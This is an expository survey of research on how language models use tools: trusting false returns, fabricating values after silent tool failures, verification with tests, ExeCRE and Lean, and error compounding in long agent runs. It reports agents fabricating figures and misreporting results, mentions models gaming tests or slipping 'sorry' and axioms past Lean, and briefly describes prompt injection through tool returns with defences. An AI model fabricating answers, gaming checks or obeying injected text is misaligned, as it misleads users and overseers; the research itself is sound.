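Yang and colleagues' code experiment shows how weakly models check an output for plausibility, but it gives little evidence of how often they go wrong with code. The programs in the experiment were correct and only their outputs were false. Real interpreters almost never return false numbers, so a model that defers to Python is nearly always right to do so. The nearest common case is a program that computes the wrong thing, as most of the faulty programs in Długosz and colleagues' study did. Comparing the result with a rough estimate can catch either fault, but rereading the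 code can expose only a faulty program.

Search and sub-agents do return false content, so what matters there is how often. Let $A_{\text{alone}}$ be a model's accuracy without the tool, $A_{\text{good}}$ its accuracy with correct returns and $A_{\text{bad}}$ its accuracy with false ones. The tool starts to do harm when the share of false returns exceeds

$$q^* = \frac{A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{alone}}}{A_{\text{good}} - A_{\text{bad}}}$$

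For the six models that Yang and colleagues also tested with correct returns, search raised accuracy from about 53% to 94.2%. When search returned plausible false results, the models adopted the false answer in 75.4% of cases, so their accuracy was at most 24.6%. Search would therefore have to mislead them on between 44% and 60% of questions before they did better without it. For the code executor, the same calculation gives between 14% and 35%. On average, then, the models are more accurate when they trust these tools, and the same holds for an extra test in which a sub-agent reported on long documents. The override rate there was 91.9%, but the models answered only 40.3% of the four-choice questions correctly on their own, compared with 99.2% with a truthful report, so some of the right answers they gave up were probably lucky guesses.

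The threshold $q^*$ is lower for a model that knows more. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) ran the same search loop on HotPotQA with correct passages, with passages from the wrong pages, and with no evidence. GPT-4o scored 65.8, 2.8 and 52.7 respectively on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, which puts $q^*$ at about 21%. Qwen2.5-7B, which knew much less, scored 44.8, 4.7 and 22.3, which puts it at 56%. Both models are old, and every search in the wrong-page condition returned wrong passages. When only the early passages were wrong and later searches worked, Qwen recovered to 39.1, so wrong passages early on did far less damage than wrong passages on every search.

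### Missing data and invented answers

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 1,024 items in which the tool never returns usable data. Each item asks for a value that exists only in an internal system, such as a customer's bank balance or a product's stock level. The test harness forces the model to call the right tool, and any retry returns the same unusable data. The only honest response is to report that the lookup failed.

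In one example, the tool reports success but gives the balance as "#Zx!!". Sethi and colleagues sort the possible responses into four kinds:

| Label | What the response does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and gives the real reason | The service returned an unreadable value, so the balance isn't available. |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | The assistant has no access to account balances. |
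| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but this may be corrupted. |
| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | The balance is $4,182.30, or: the balance is #Zx!!. |

Unfaithful refusals and fabrications both count as dishonest. A refusal that cites the tool's limits can be true if the tool really doesn't offer the requested value. This applied to 336 items, so the main results cover the other 688. Under a prompt typical of deployed systems, which tells the model to base its answer on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash was dishonest in 14.10% of cases, nearly all of them fabrications. There was one case of hedging in 5,111 responses.

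The rate depended mostly on whether the tool signalled its failure, meaning that the return itself reported an error:

| Failure | Does the return report an error? | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | yes | 0.0% |
| Timeout | yes | 0.0% |
| Value replaced by [REDACTED] | no | 45.3% |
| Value corrupted, as in #Zx!! | no | 23.3% |
| Information out of date or unavailable | no | 18.6% |
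| Needed field missing | no | 14.0% |
| Empty result | no | 8.1% |
| Return cut off before the value | no | 3.5% |

The overall rate of 14.10% is an average over equal numbers of the eight failure types, so a system with a different mix of failures would have a different rate. The 45.3% rate may also overstate how often users would be misled, because it counts repeating the placeholder as fabrication. A user who reads that a balance is "[REDACTED]" is unlikely to be deceived, unlike one who reads that it is $4,182.30, but the published rates combine the two cases.

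#### Newer models and longer tasks

Sethi and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and three other models, all from 2025. Work on newer models confirms that silent failures cause more fabrication than signalled ones, but does not confirm that signalled failures are harmless. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4, on multi-step tasks with real files, databases and a local web server. In 2,100 runs with an injected fault, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time and asserted a wrong answer 17.3% of the time.

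Agents fabricated information after 38.3% of the faults that returned part of the data, but also after 15.3% of permission refusals and 14.7% of timeouts. One probable reason for the difference from Sethi and colleagues' zeros is that agents in these tasks can still build an answer from other material after one call fails.

The harm from truncated data seems to depend on whether the remaining data still supports a plausible answer. Truncation was the least harmful silent failure in Sethi and colleagues' test, where it removes the value the user asked for, so there is nothing to report. It was the most harmful in Kaynar and colleagues' study. In one of their tasks, a query returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750.

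Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only its content. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. Agents rarely questioned partial data, and in 91% of the runs with partial or malformed returns they repeated the call at most once. Removing the written reasoning before each action left accuracy unchanged but raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%, so written reasoning helps agents catch some bad returns.

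### How often real tools fail silently

All of these experiments inject faults, but their rates matter because many real services don't report their failures. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong queries to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one such query as if nothing were wrong. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count, in one case 691 times too large. A model can easily misname a filter, for instance by writing "organism=human" where the database expects a different notation.

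*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same behaviour in commercial services. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the query used the service's own term, "vp", and none when it used "vice_president". Writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" made the service drop that filter and return 160,884 people. When 12 models used services like this in a full agent loop, they detected the silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases they told the user that something didn't exist when it did, and in 12% they invented a figure.

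These faults begin with a badly formed query, so in the error budget they are partly failures of $f'$. The service could have returned error messages instead, which a model handles much better. Neither study measures how often such queries occur in ordinary use.

### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy has to reduce the harm from bad tool results without making the model disregard good ones. The table lists the rate of bad answers before and after each remedy, and accuracy when the tools work. The studies count bad answers differently, so only rows from the same study can be compared.

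| Remedy | Study | Bad answers after faulty returns | Accuracy with working tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to compare search results with prior knowledge | Yang and colleagues | 75.4% → 67.6% | 94.2% → 90.9% |
| Prompt to check conflicts with a different search | Yang and colleagues | 75.4% → 70.0% | 94.2% → 94.2% |
| Prompt to check conflicting code output another way | Yang and colleagues | 40.2% → 30.4% | 99.8% → 99.9% |
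| Required status line before the answer | Sethi and colleagues | 14.1% → 0.9% | not tested |
| Prompt never to fabricate | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% → 13.7% | not reported |
| Second model that monitors the agent | Kaynar and colleagues | 17.3% → 10.8% | not reported |
| Warning after a failed consistency check | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 70.1% | 84.9% → 86.3% |
| The same warning, plus permission not to answer | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 18.2% | 84.9% → 83.5% |
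| Harness withholds results that fail the check | Dip and colleagues | 74.0% → 1.7% | 84.9% → 84.9% |

#### Prompts

Verification prompts tell the model to check a return that conflicts with what it knows. They barely reduce accuracy when the tools work, but they also help only a little. In search, the small benefit is partly due to the experiment's design, since Yang and colleagues removed the right answer from the falsified results and a second search had little chance of finding it. Telling the model to compare returns with its own knowledge reduced adoption of false results more, but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points, presumably because the model also rejected some correct results.

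*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains from a prompt that warned models about tool failures. When a tool returned one plausible but wrong result, the warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's task completion from 6.75% to 43.25% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. With working tools, it lowered their scores by 2.5 and 0.75 points, respectively. Both models completed roughly 70% or more of tasks without faults, and calling the tool again would have produced the right result, so even the improved scores are poor.

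The most effective prompt was Sethi and colleagues' addition, which makes the model write a line declaring the retrieval OK or FAILED before it answers. With it, 92 of the 688 responses changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. Two other prompts told the model to verify the return but didn't give it a failed state to declare, and 4.5% and 6.5% of responses were still dishonest. Sethi and colleagues conclude that models fabricate largely because the prompt asks for an answer and offers no alternative. None of the nine agent frameworks whose prompts they examined specifies what to do when a tool fails. The addition also worked in three of those frameworks, though less completely. In CrewAI, dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

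However, the test has no items with a usable return. A model that wrote FAILED every time would get a perfect score, so we don't know how often the prompt would make models reject usable returns in ordinary use. The added text also lists what counts as a failure, including redacted placeholders, unreadable text and empty results, which are close to the failures in the test. Sethi and colleagues checked the prompt on new subject areas but not on new kinds of failure.

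Telling a model never to fabricate probably works only when the tool's output shows that something went wrong. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, this instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% after permission errors but left it at about 40% when the data was partial. Their monitoring model had the same weakness. It began watching only after an error appeared, so it never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial data.

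#### Taking the decision away from the model

Dip and colleagues distinguish noticing a fault from acting on it. In their test, models must report how many records in a catalogue match two or three conditions, and the faulty service returns a wrong but plausible count. Seven open models reported a wrong count in 74.0% of these runs, and three versions of GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89%. The models could not have detected the error from the count alone.

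The harness can find the fault by sending more queries, because the number of records that match A and B plus the number that match A but not B must equal the number that match A. A service that ignores B breaks this rule. Telling the open models that a count had failed the check barely changed their answers, although their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43. Also allowing them to reply that the count can't be determined reduced wrong answers to 18.2%, but the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models. Giving them that option without the check had no effect. Only withholding the failed count worked for every model.

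The check's drawback showed up in the faulty runs, where the models now mostly answered that they couldn't tell and their share of right answers dropped from 16.4% to 2.4%. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues devised afterwards, wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and right answers halved. A plain warning cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%, but it also lowered the model's accuracy with a working service from 98.6% to 77.8%. When the three GPT-5.6 models had to run the check themselves, they almost stopped giving wrong counts, but their accuracy on working services fell from 92.1% to 20.4%. The rule for counts shows how little work a check can take when the data has a known structure.

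#### Training, labels and better tools

Changing the model itself has worked less well so far. Yang and colleagues trained three open models on examples of good behaviour with search. Training on successful runs lowered all three models' accuracy when the search results were correct, by as much as 11 points. Direct preference optimization, with pairs that favoured resisting a false result over adopting it, reduced the adoption of false results by 1 to 5 points but also lowered accuracy by up to 1.7 points.

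A simple classifier could tell false returns from correct ones almost perfectly from the models' internal activations, even when the model had accepted the false number. Shifting the activations slightly along the direction that separates the two lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption of false numbers from 58% to 45% without loss of accuracy. A shift four times as large lowered it to 3%, but the model then solved only 10% of problems with a working executor.

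Providers can label their results instead. Marking search results as low in reliability reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%. Li and colleagues got a much larger effect by preventing the fault. In the services they tested, a tool's description often gave only one or two examples of the accepted terms, and the 12 models failed to use an accepted term in all 88 attempts. When Li and colleagues put the full list of terms into the tool's schema, the models had no such failures in 89 attempts. When the schema already stated a rule that software could check, all 111 queries that broke it returned an explicit error, but when the rule appeared only in the description, 44 of 61 bad queries failed silently.

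### Returns that contain instructions

A tool's return can also contain text that tries to direct the model, which is called prompt injection. A web page might include a sentence telling AI systems to recommend a certain product or send the user's files somewhere. The attack is possible because the page's text and the user's request enter the same context, and only training leads the model to treat the first as data and the second as an instruction. Developers therefore train models to give text from tools the lowest priority, below the system prompt and the user, as Sethi and colleagues note. The adoption rates above don't measure how well this works, because a model can ignore a page's orders and still repeat its false claims. To limit the damage when training fails, a harness can also restrict what the agent can do after it reads outside text, for example by blocking outgoing messages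 that the user hasn't approved.

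## Using tools to check answers

PAL's interpreter computes an answer. A tool can also test an answer the model already has, as Dip and colleagues' harness did when it checked whether record counts added up. If the model sets up the problem incorrectly, the interpreter runs the incorrect program. A test can catch the error because it can start from a different part of the question.

In Długosz and colleagues' problem about reaching a total of 238 toys, a program that leaves out the stacking rings prints 120 bouncy balls. A test shows this is wrong by adding the 120 to the blocks, stuffed animals and rings, since 71 + 47 + 30 + 120 is 268, not 238. Testing is also often easier than solving. Here the solver has to work backward from the total, while the test only adds.

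The test helps only if it doesn't repeat the mistake. A model that accidentally left out the rings will probably include them in the test, but one that overlooked them while reading will add 71, 47 and 120, get 238 and accept its answer. Many of the confirmatory calls that Su and colleagues counted as waste have this weakness because they rerun the model's own formulation of the problem.

The value of a check depends on how many wrong answers it catches and how many right ones it rejects. If a share $p$ of answers is right to begin with, and the check catches a share $d$ of the wrong ones and wrongly rejects a share $a$ of the right ones, then

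$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{p\,(1-a)}{p\,(1-a) + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

Suppose a system is right 84% of the time, and a check catches half of its errors and rejects 2% of its right answers. Then 91% of the accepted answers are right, and the check rejects about one answer in ten. If the model revises the rejected answers, false alarms do more harm, because a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

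### Running the code and reading the errors

A program can run without crashing and still give a wrong answer, but a crash gives the model useful information, which early methods for checking answers used.

In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (2023), the model writes a program, explains it, and revises it after feedback such as an error message or a failed unit test (a check that runs code on one input and compares the output with a known answer). When there are no unit tests, the model explains its code line by line in ordinary language, a technique programmers call rubber duck debugging. The paper reports that this also helps. The explanation adds no outside evidence, so it can help only by making the model reread its work.

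In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), a model answers a question, checks the answer with a search engine or code interpreter, writes a criticism and revises the answer, for up to three rounds on factual questions. The paper also tests the same procedure without the tool, to separate the benefit of the tool from the benefit of rereading. The table below shows the results for ChatGPT in early 2023. The first three rows give the percentage of word problems answered correctly, and the last three measure word overlap with the correct answer on factual questions.

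| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool | Revised with the tool, wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 83.9 |
| SVAMP | 82.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 89.0 |
| TabMWP (problems with tables) | 75.0 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 94.0 |
| AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 | 79.9 |
| TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 | 86.6 |
| HotPotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 | 56.9 |

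On GSM8K, rereading alone accounts for 4.5 of the 5.7 points gained, and the interpreter adds little. On AmbigNQ, search accounts for most of the 10.6 points gained. This is expected, since a model can catch its own algebra slip by rereading but needs an outside source for a fact it never learned.

The results in the last column depend on an answer key, because only wrong answers were revised. On GSM8K, those revisions raised accuracy by 11.4 points. Revising every answer raised it by half as much, so the procedure spoiled about one right answer for every two wrong ones it fixed. The prompt may be partly responsible, because its question, "What's the problem with the above answer?", implies that there is one. The ChatGPT model tested is long out of date, but wrongly flagging correct answers remains a problem for newer models.

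### Tests and the cases they miss

Passing tests shows only that a program is right on the cases tried. Suppose a shop accepts a coupon when the subtotal is at least 25 and the basket has at least three items. A program that requires a subtotal above 25 is wrong only when the subtotal is exactly 25. If 300 random tests draw whole-number subtotals from 1 to 100, there is a 5% chance that none of them uses 25. If they draw from 1 to 10,000, the chance is 97%.

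A model can also pass tests without solving the task, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the listed outputs. If training rewards only passing the tests, it rewards that program as much as a real solution. Programming benchmarks therefore publish a few tests and keep the rest hidden. Such a program fails the hidden tests, but a model can't use them to check its work, and outside a benchmark there may be no tests at all. The model can write its own tests, but it has to work out the expected outputs itself, and if it gets one wrong, a correct program will fail.

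#### Estimating reliability from agreement

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExeCRE*, get the outputs from other programs. Their method works in five steps:

1. The model writes ten reference programs for the problem, using slow, brute-force methods that are easier to get right.
2. Software generates hundreds of random inputs that fit the problem's rules and runs every reference program on them.
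3. A statistical model estimates each program's reliability from the pattern of agreement.
4. If the best program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the tests. If none does, the method uses only the public tests.
5. The model revises its real solution whenever a test fails.

Dong and colleagues use the coupon rule to show how counting votes, the obvious way to do step 3, can fail. Programs A, B and C are correct, but D and E wrongly require a subtotal above 25, and F and G wrongly require more than three items.

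| Subtotal, items | A, B, C | D, E | F, G | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 5 | valid | invalid | valid | valid |
| 40, 3 | valid | valid | invalid | valid |
| 25, 3 | valid | invalid | invalid | invalid |

On the last input, two different bugs produce the same wrong output, and the majority is wrong. This explains the table better than assuming the majority is always right, because it means A, B and C make no errors. If the majority were always right, all seven programs would have the same error rate of one in three.

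ExeCRE finds such explanations with the Dawid–Skene model, a method from 1979 for combining labels from annotators who make mistakes. It estimates $p_1$, the share of inputs on which the majority is right, and $p_0$, the share on which it is wrong. For each program it also estimates $\pi_{11}$, how often the program sides with a right majority, and $\pi_{00}$, how often it opposes a wrong one. The reliability score is

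$$\alpha = p_1\,\pi_{11} + p_0\,\pi_{00}$$

In the coupon example, with $p_1 = 2/3$, this gives A, B and C a score of 1 and the others 1/3. Simple voting gives 13/21 and 11/21, which hardly separates the two groups.

#### Gains over self-review

Dong and colleagues compared ExeCRE with TextGrad, in which the model criticises its own code in words and revises it. They used 182 contest problems from the first months of 2025 and averaged over five runs:

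| Model | First solution | TextGrad | ExeCRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.5% | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 27.4% | 31.5% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 19.4% | 21.0% |

ExeCRE beats TextGrad by 1 to 3 points, and scores vary by about a point between runs, so the gain for Qwen could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 may also have seen these problems in training, since its training data runs to August 2025.

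The difference in false alarms is much larger. With GPT-5.2, TextGrad criticised programs that were already correct on 113 of the 182 problems, and ExeCRE did so on 14. GPT-5.2's first solution was right on about 114 problems, so TextGrad apparently criticised nearly every correct program. Most of the needless revisions must have left the code correct, because TextGrad still raised the score by 7 points, but they used extra computation.

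ExeCRE's advantage in picking reference programs is less clear. Dong and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge the programs without running them, and scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted programs that are right) with recall (the share of right programs that are accepted). ExeCRE scored 76.6 and the model's judgment 60.5, but the model's judgment had higher precision, at 94% against 87%. The model accepted about 52 programs, of which 3 were wrong, while ExeCRE accepted about 94, of which 13 were wrong. So execution mainly lets the method use many more good programs, but it also lets in some more bad ones. The outputs of the 13 wrong programs had agreed with those of other programs on hundreds of inputs, yet the programs failed the hidden tests.

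#### Programs that share a bug

The statistical model assumes that the programs make their mistakes independently, but all ten come from one language model reading one problem statement. If the language model misreads "at least 25" as "more than 25" every time, the ten programs agree on every input and all get a top score. If eight programs share the misreading and two don't, the outputs look the same as if eight programs were right and two shared a bug. Testing more inputs doesn't help, because the outputs don't show which group read the problem correctly. Majority voting among chains of thought fails in the same way.

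Dong and colleagues report that this effect is small. They grouped problems by how many distinct patterns of wrong output the programs produced. ExeCRE adopted a wrong program in 10.2% of cases when all the wrong programs behaved identically, and in 10.0% when there were five or more patterns. However, the test includes only problems where at least one program was right, and in the group with identical wrong programs, an average of just 1.9 out of ten programs were wrong. The test therefore hardly covers the dangerous case, in which most programs share a bug. With LLaMA-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models, half of the adopted programs were wrong.

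A system can also use the same score to decide whether to run code. On GSM8K, Dong and colleagues ran a program only if its reliability was high enough, and otherwise had the model answer directly. This raised accuracy from 90.3% to 93.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 75.2% to 78.9% for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker can establish that a claim holds in every case. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean, the proof checker that mathematicians use most, is also a programming language, so a language model can write Lean proofs the same way it writes Python code. Lean's library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000 theorems that a new proof can cite.

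Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ j, a + b = 2 * j := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if two natural numbers are each twice some number, so is their sum. The remaining lines prove this by naming the numbers' halves $k$ and $m$ and using $k + m$ as half of the sum. The built-in procedure omega handles the arithmetic.

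Lean translates these commands into elementary logical steps, and a small program at its core, the kernel, checks each one, so a bug in omega can't produce a false theorem. If the model proposes $k \times m$ instead, Lean returns an error and the model can try again. Lean thus always signals a wrong step in a proof, and models handle signalled failures much better than silent ones.

#### A correct proof of the wrong statement

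The kernel can't check whether the statement is the one the user meant. Lean accepts a one-line proof that 200 − 93 − 39 − 6 = 62. The equation is true, but 62 is the wrong answer to the bakery problem.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, has a subtler example. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is 3 or more. A natural attempt to write it in Lean says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$, the two sides differ. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false, and a model asked to settle it could prove the opposite:

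```lean
theorem fermat_is_false :
    ¬ ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n := by
  intro h
  exact h 0 0 0 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
```

The proof assumes the statement, applies it to $a = b = c = 0$ with exponent 3, and gets $0^3 + 0^3 \ne 0^3$, which is false. The proof is valid and Fermat's Last Theorem is still true, because the statement has the theorem's name but omits the requirement that $a$, $b$ and $c$ be positive. Adding that requirement fixes the statement.

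People tend to notice a misstatement that makes a claim false, because they can't prove the claim. A misstatement that makes the claim too weak is more dangerous, because the claim can still be proved. If the condition on $n$ read $n < 0$, no natural number would satisfy it, and a proof would take one line.

A proof checker makes the execution of an argument almost perfectly reliable. The remaining term in the error budget is $f'$, here the chance that the formal statement matches the informal one.

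#### The OpenAI manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial results for 372 mathematics problems. About 45% came with Lean code. OpenAI warned in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Xena notes that none of the three had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error because the next step no longer follows. But this was a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts lacked code, so it could easily have fallen among those by chance. It is therefore weak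 evidence of how much Lean reduced errors in the manuscripts that had code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider normal for mathematics at this level.

Of the 290 theorems in the release that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38, or 13%, where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one manuscript proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. A result that comes with Lean code has therefore not necessarily been proved in Lean. This isn't a case of a model cheating on a test, since OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems.

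Those 38 cases are gaps in coverage, which a reader can spot by comparing the code with the paper. Subtle mistranslations, like the one with Fermat's Last Theorem, are harder to count. As of mid-November, nobody had systematically compared the statements for many of the manuscripts, though Xena gives no reason to expect that they will fail.

#### Checking the statement

Someone who trusts the kernel can skip the proof and read only the statement, which may save a great deal of work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran to 13 million lines, while the statement fits on a line or two. The proof was generated in 11 days, according to Hales, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can pack, took people about 20 work-years before AI could do the translation. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) argues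 that any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model can now have their papers checked.

Some statements are long, however, because Mathlib doesn't yet define everything they mention. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena mentions no one who claims to have checked all of these definitions, and considers the proof the best evidence that they are correct. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

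The person checking also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to examine 13 million lines of code, an ordinary computer ran out of memory, and the check needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A model can also get past the checker without proving the theorem. Lean lets the writer mark a gap with the word `sorry`, which produces a warning instead of an error, or add a new axiom, an assumption that needs no proof. A single command exposes both tricks by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on. The kernel could also have a bug that lets a false proof through, and Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, published a post-mortem of one such bug in August 2026. Running the proof through a second, separately written kernel reduces this risk, because a false proof would have to exploit a bug in both.

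## Repeated runs, long tasks and actions with consequences

Most agent tasks have no checker like Lean's kernel to reject a wrong step. An agent that handles refund requests may need to get 20 steps right for each customer, and it can send the money before anyone has looked at its reasoning. A score on single questions is a poor guide to how often such an agent completes the whole job correctly.

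### Errors over many steps

Suppose each step succeeds with probability $p$, and the outcome of one step has no effect on the others. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is then

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

An agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes 50 steps without an error 61% of the time, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that its chance of an error-free run drops below half at 69 steps. To complete 100 steps without an error 90% of the time, an agent can make only about one error in every 950 steps.

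The formula treats every error as fatal, but agents can repair some of them. If an agent notices and repairs a share $r$ of its errors, its effective success rate per step becomes

$$p' = 1 - (1-p)(1-r)$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $r = 0.8$, one error in five remains, so $p'$ is 0.99 and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to about 82%. A quick check after each step, such as a unit test, can therefore help as much as switching to a model that makes a fifth as many mistakes.

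A recovery rate of 0.8 is optimistic for small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) measured recovery in Qwen3-8B on two sets of multi-turn tool tasks, with GPT-5.6 Terra marking the wrong steps and judging whether the agent later fixed them. The agent made at least one error in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other, and it fixed 18.7% of its wrong steps. With $r = 0.187$, the 20-step example succeeds 44% of the time instead of 82%. Larger models may well recover more often.

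The formula for $p'$ also assumes that the agent repairs an error at once, but it may work for a while with a damaged file or a false assumption before it notices. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* models this with clean, contaminated and failed states. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$ and fails permanently with probability 0.05. After 100 steps, the chance that the run is clean is 5% if $r$ is 0, 36% if $r$ is 0.1 and 73% if $r$ is 0.5. The parameters are illustrative, but the results show how much a long run depends on noticing errors early.

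### Errors that come in clusters

Agents are more likely to make a mistake right after another mistake, so the steps of a task are not independent. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), a step in a software engineering task was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

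One wrong step can cause another, for example when an agent edits the wrong file and then builds on the edit. Errors can also cluster because some tasks are harder, even if no error causes another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that task difficulty may explain part of this clustering, because errors are not assigned at random.

Clustered errors leave more runs error-free than independent errors would at the same average rate. With the software engineering figures, an agent makes an error on about 4.8% of its steps in the long run. If those errors were independent, it would finish 20 steps without one 37% of the time. Because they cluster, it does so 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$), and the errors are concentrated in the remaining runs.

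*Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues the opposite, that correlated errors make long tasks fail faster than $p^n$ predicts. Its derivation is right that correlation raises the variance of the number of errors, but if the average stays the same, higher variance usually means more runs with many errors and more runs with none. For two steps, positive correlation always makes it more likely that both are right. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful baseline, not a confirmed law. It concludes that runs tend to go well or go badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

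Agents often mention a mistake in their reasoning but don't correct it. In *Locating Hidden Failures*, agents never solved the task in 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. Their reasoning never mentioned the first mistake in 38.5% of these runs, and they continued without correcting it in 72.6%. So in at least a third of these runs, the agent mentioned the mistake and continued anyway. Language models made these judgments, so the exact shares are uncertain.

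### Succeeding every time and succeeding once

An agent that does the same job every working day with a 99% success rate has only an 8% chance of getting through 250 days without a failure. To raise that chance to 90%, its failure rate would have to fall to about one in 2,400 runs.

*τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. An agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the company's policies and changes records in a database. The benchmark introduced pass^k, the chance that all $k$ runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It comes from code generation, where unit tests can pick out the program that works.

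If an agent succeeds in $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task, *τ-bench* estimates the two by

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k} \qquad \text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate takes every possible group of $k$ runs out of the $n$ and counts the share in which all succeeded, or in which at least one did. Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each, and $k$ is 3:

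| Task | Successes in 5 runs | Average accuracy | pass^3 | pass@3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Change of booking | 4 | 80% | 40% | 100% |
| Cancellation | 1 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Average | | 67% | 47% | 87% |

For the booking task, only four of the ten possible groups of three runs leave out the failed run, so its pass^3 is 40%. Cubing the average accuracy would give 30% instead of 47%, because that treats all three tasks as equally hard.

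Pass@k is the right measure when someone can check the results and throw away the failures. It is misleading for refunds, because an agent that pays the wrong amount twice before getting it right still counts as successful.

### How consistent the 2026 models are

Several 2026 benchmarks run each task more than once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) runs each business workflow 20 times. *E-Bench* (2026) tests multi-step work on product data and gives no partial credit. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) uses tasks in enterprise software, and *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) has 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures.

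| Benchmark | Model | Runs ($k$) | Average accuracy | At least one run succeeds | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | n/a | 46.9% |
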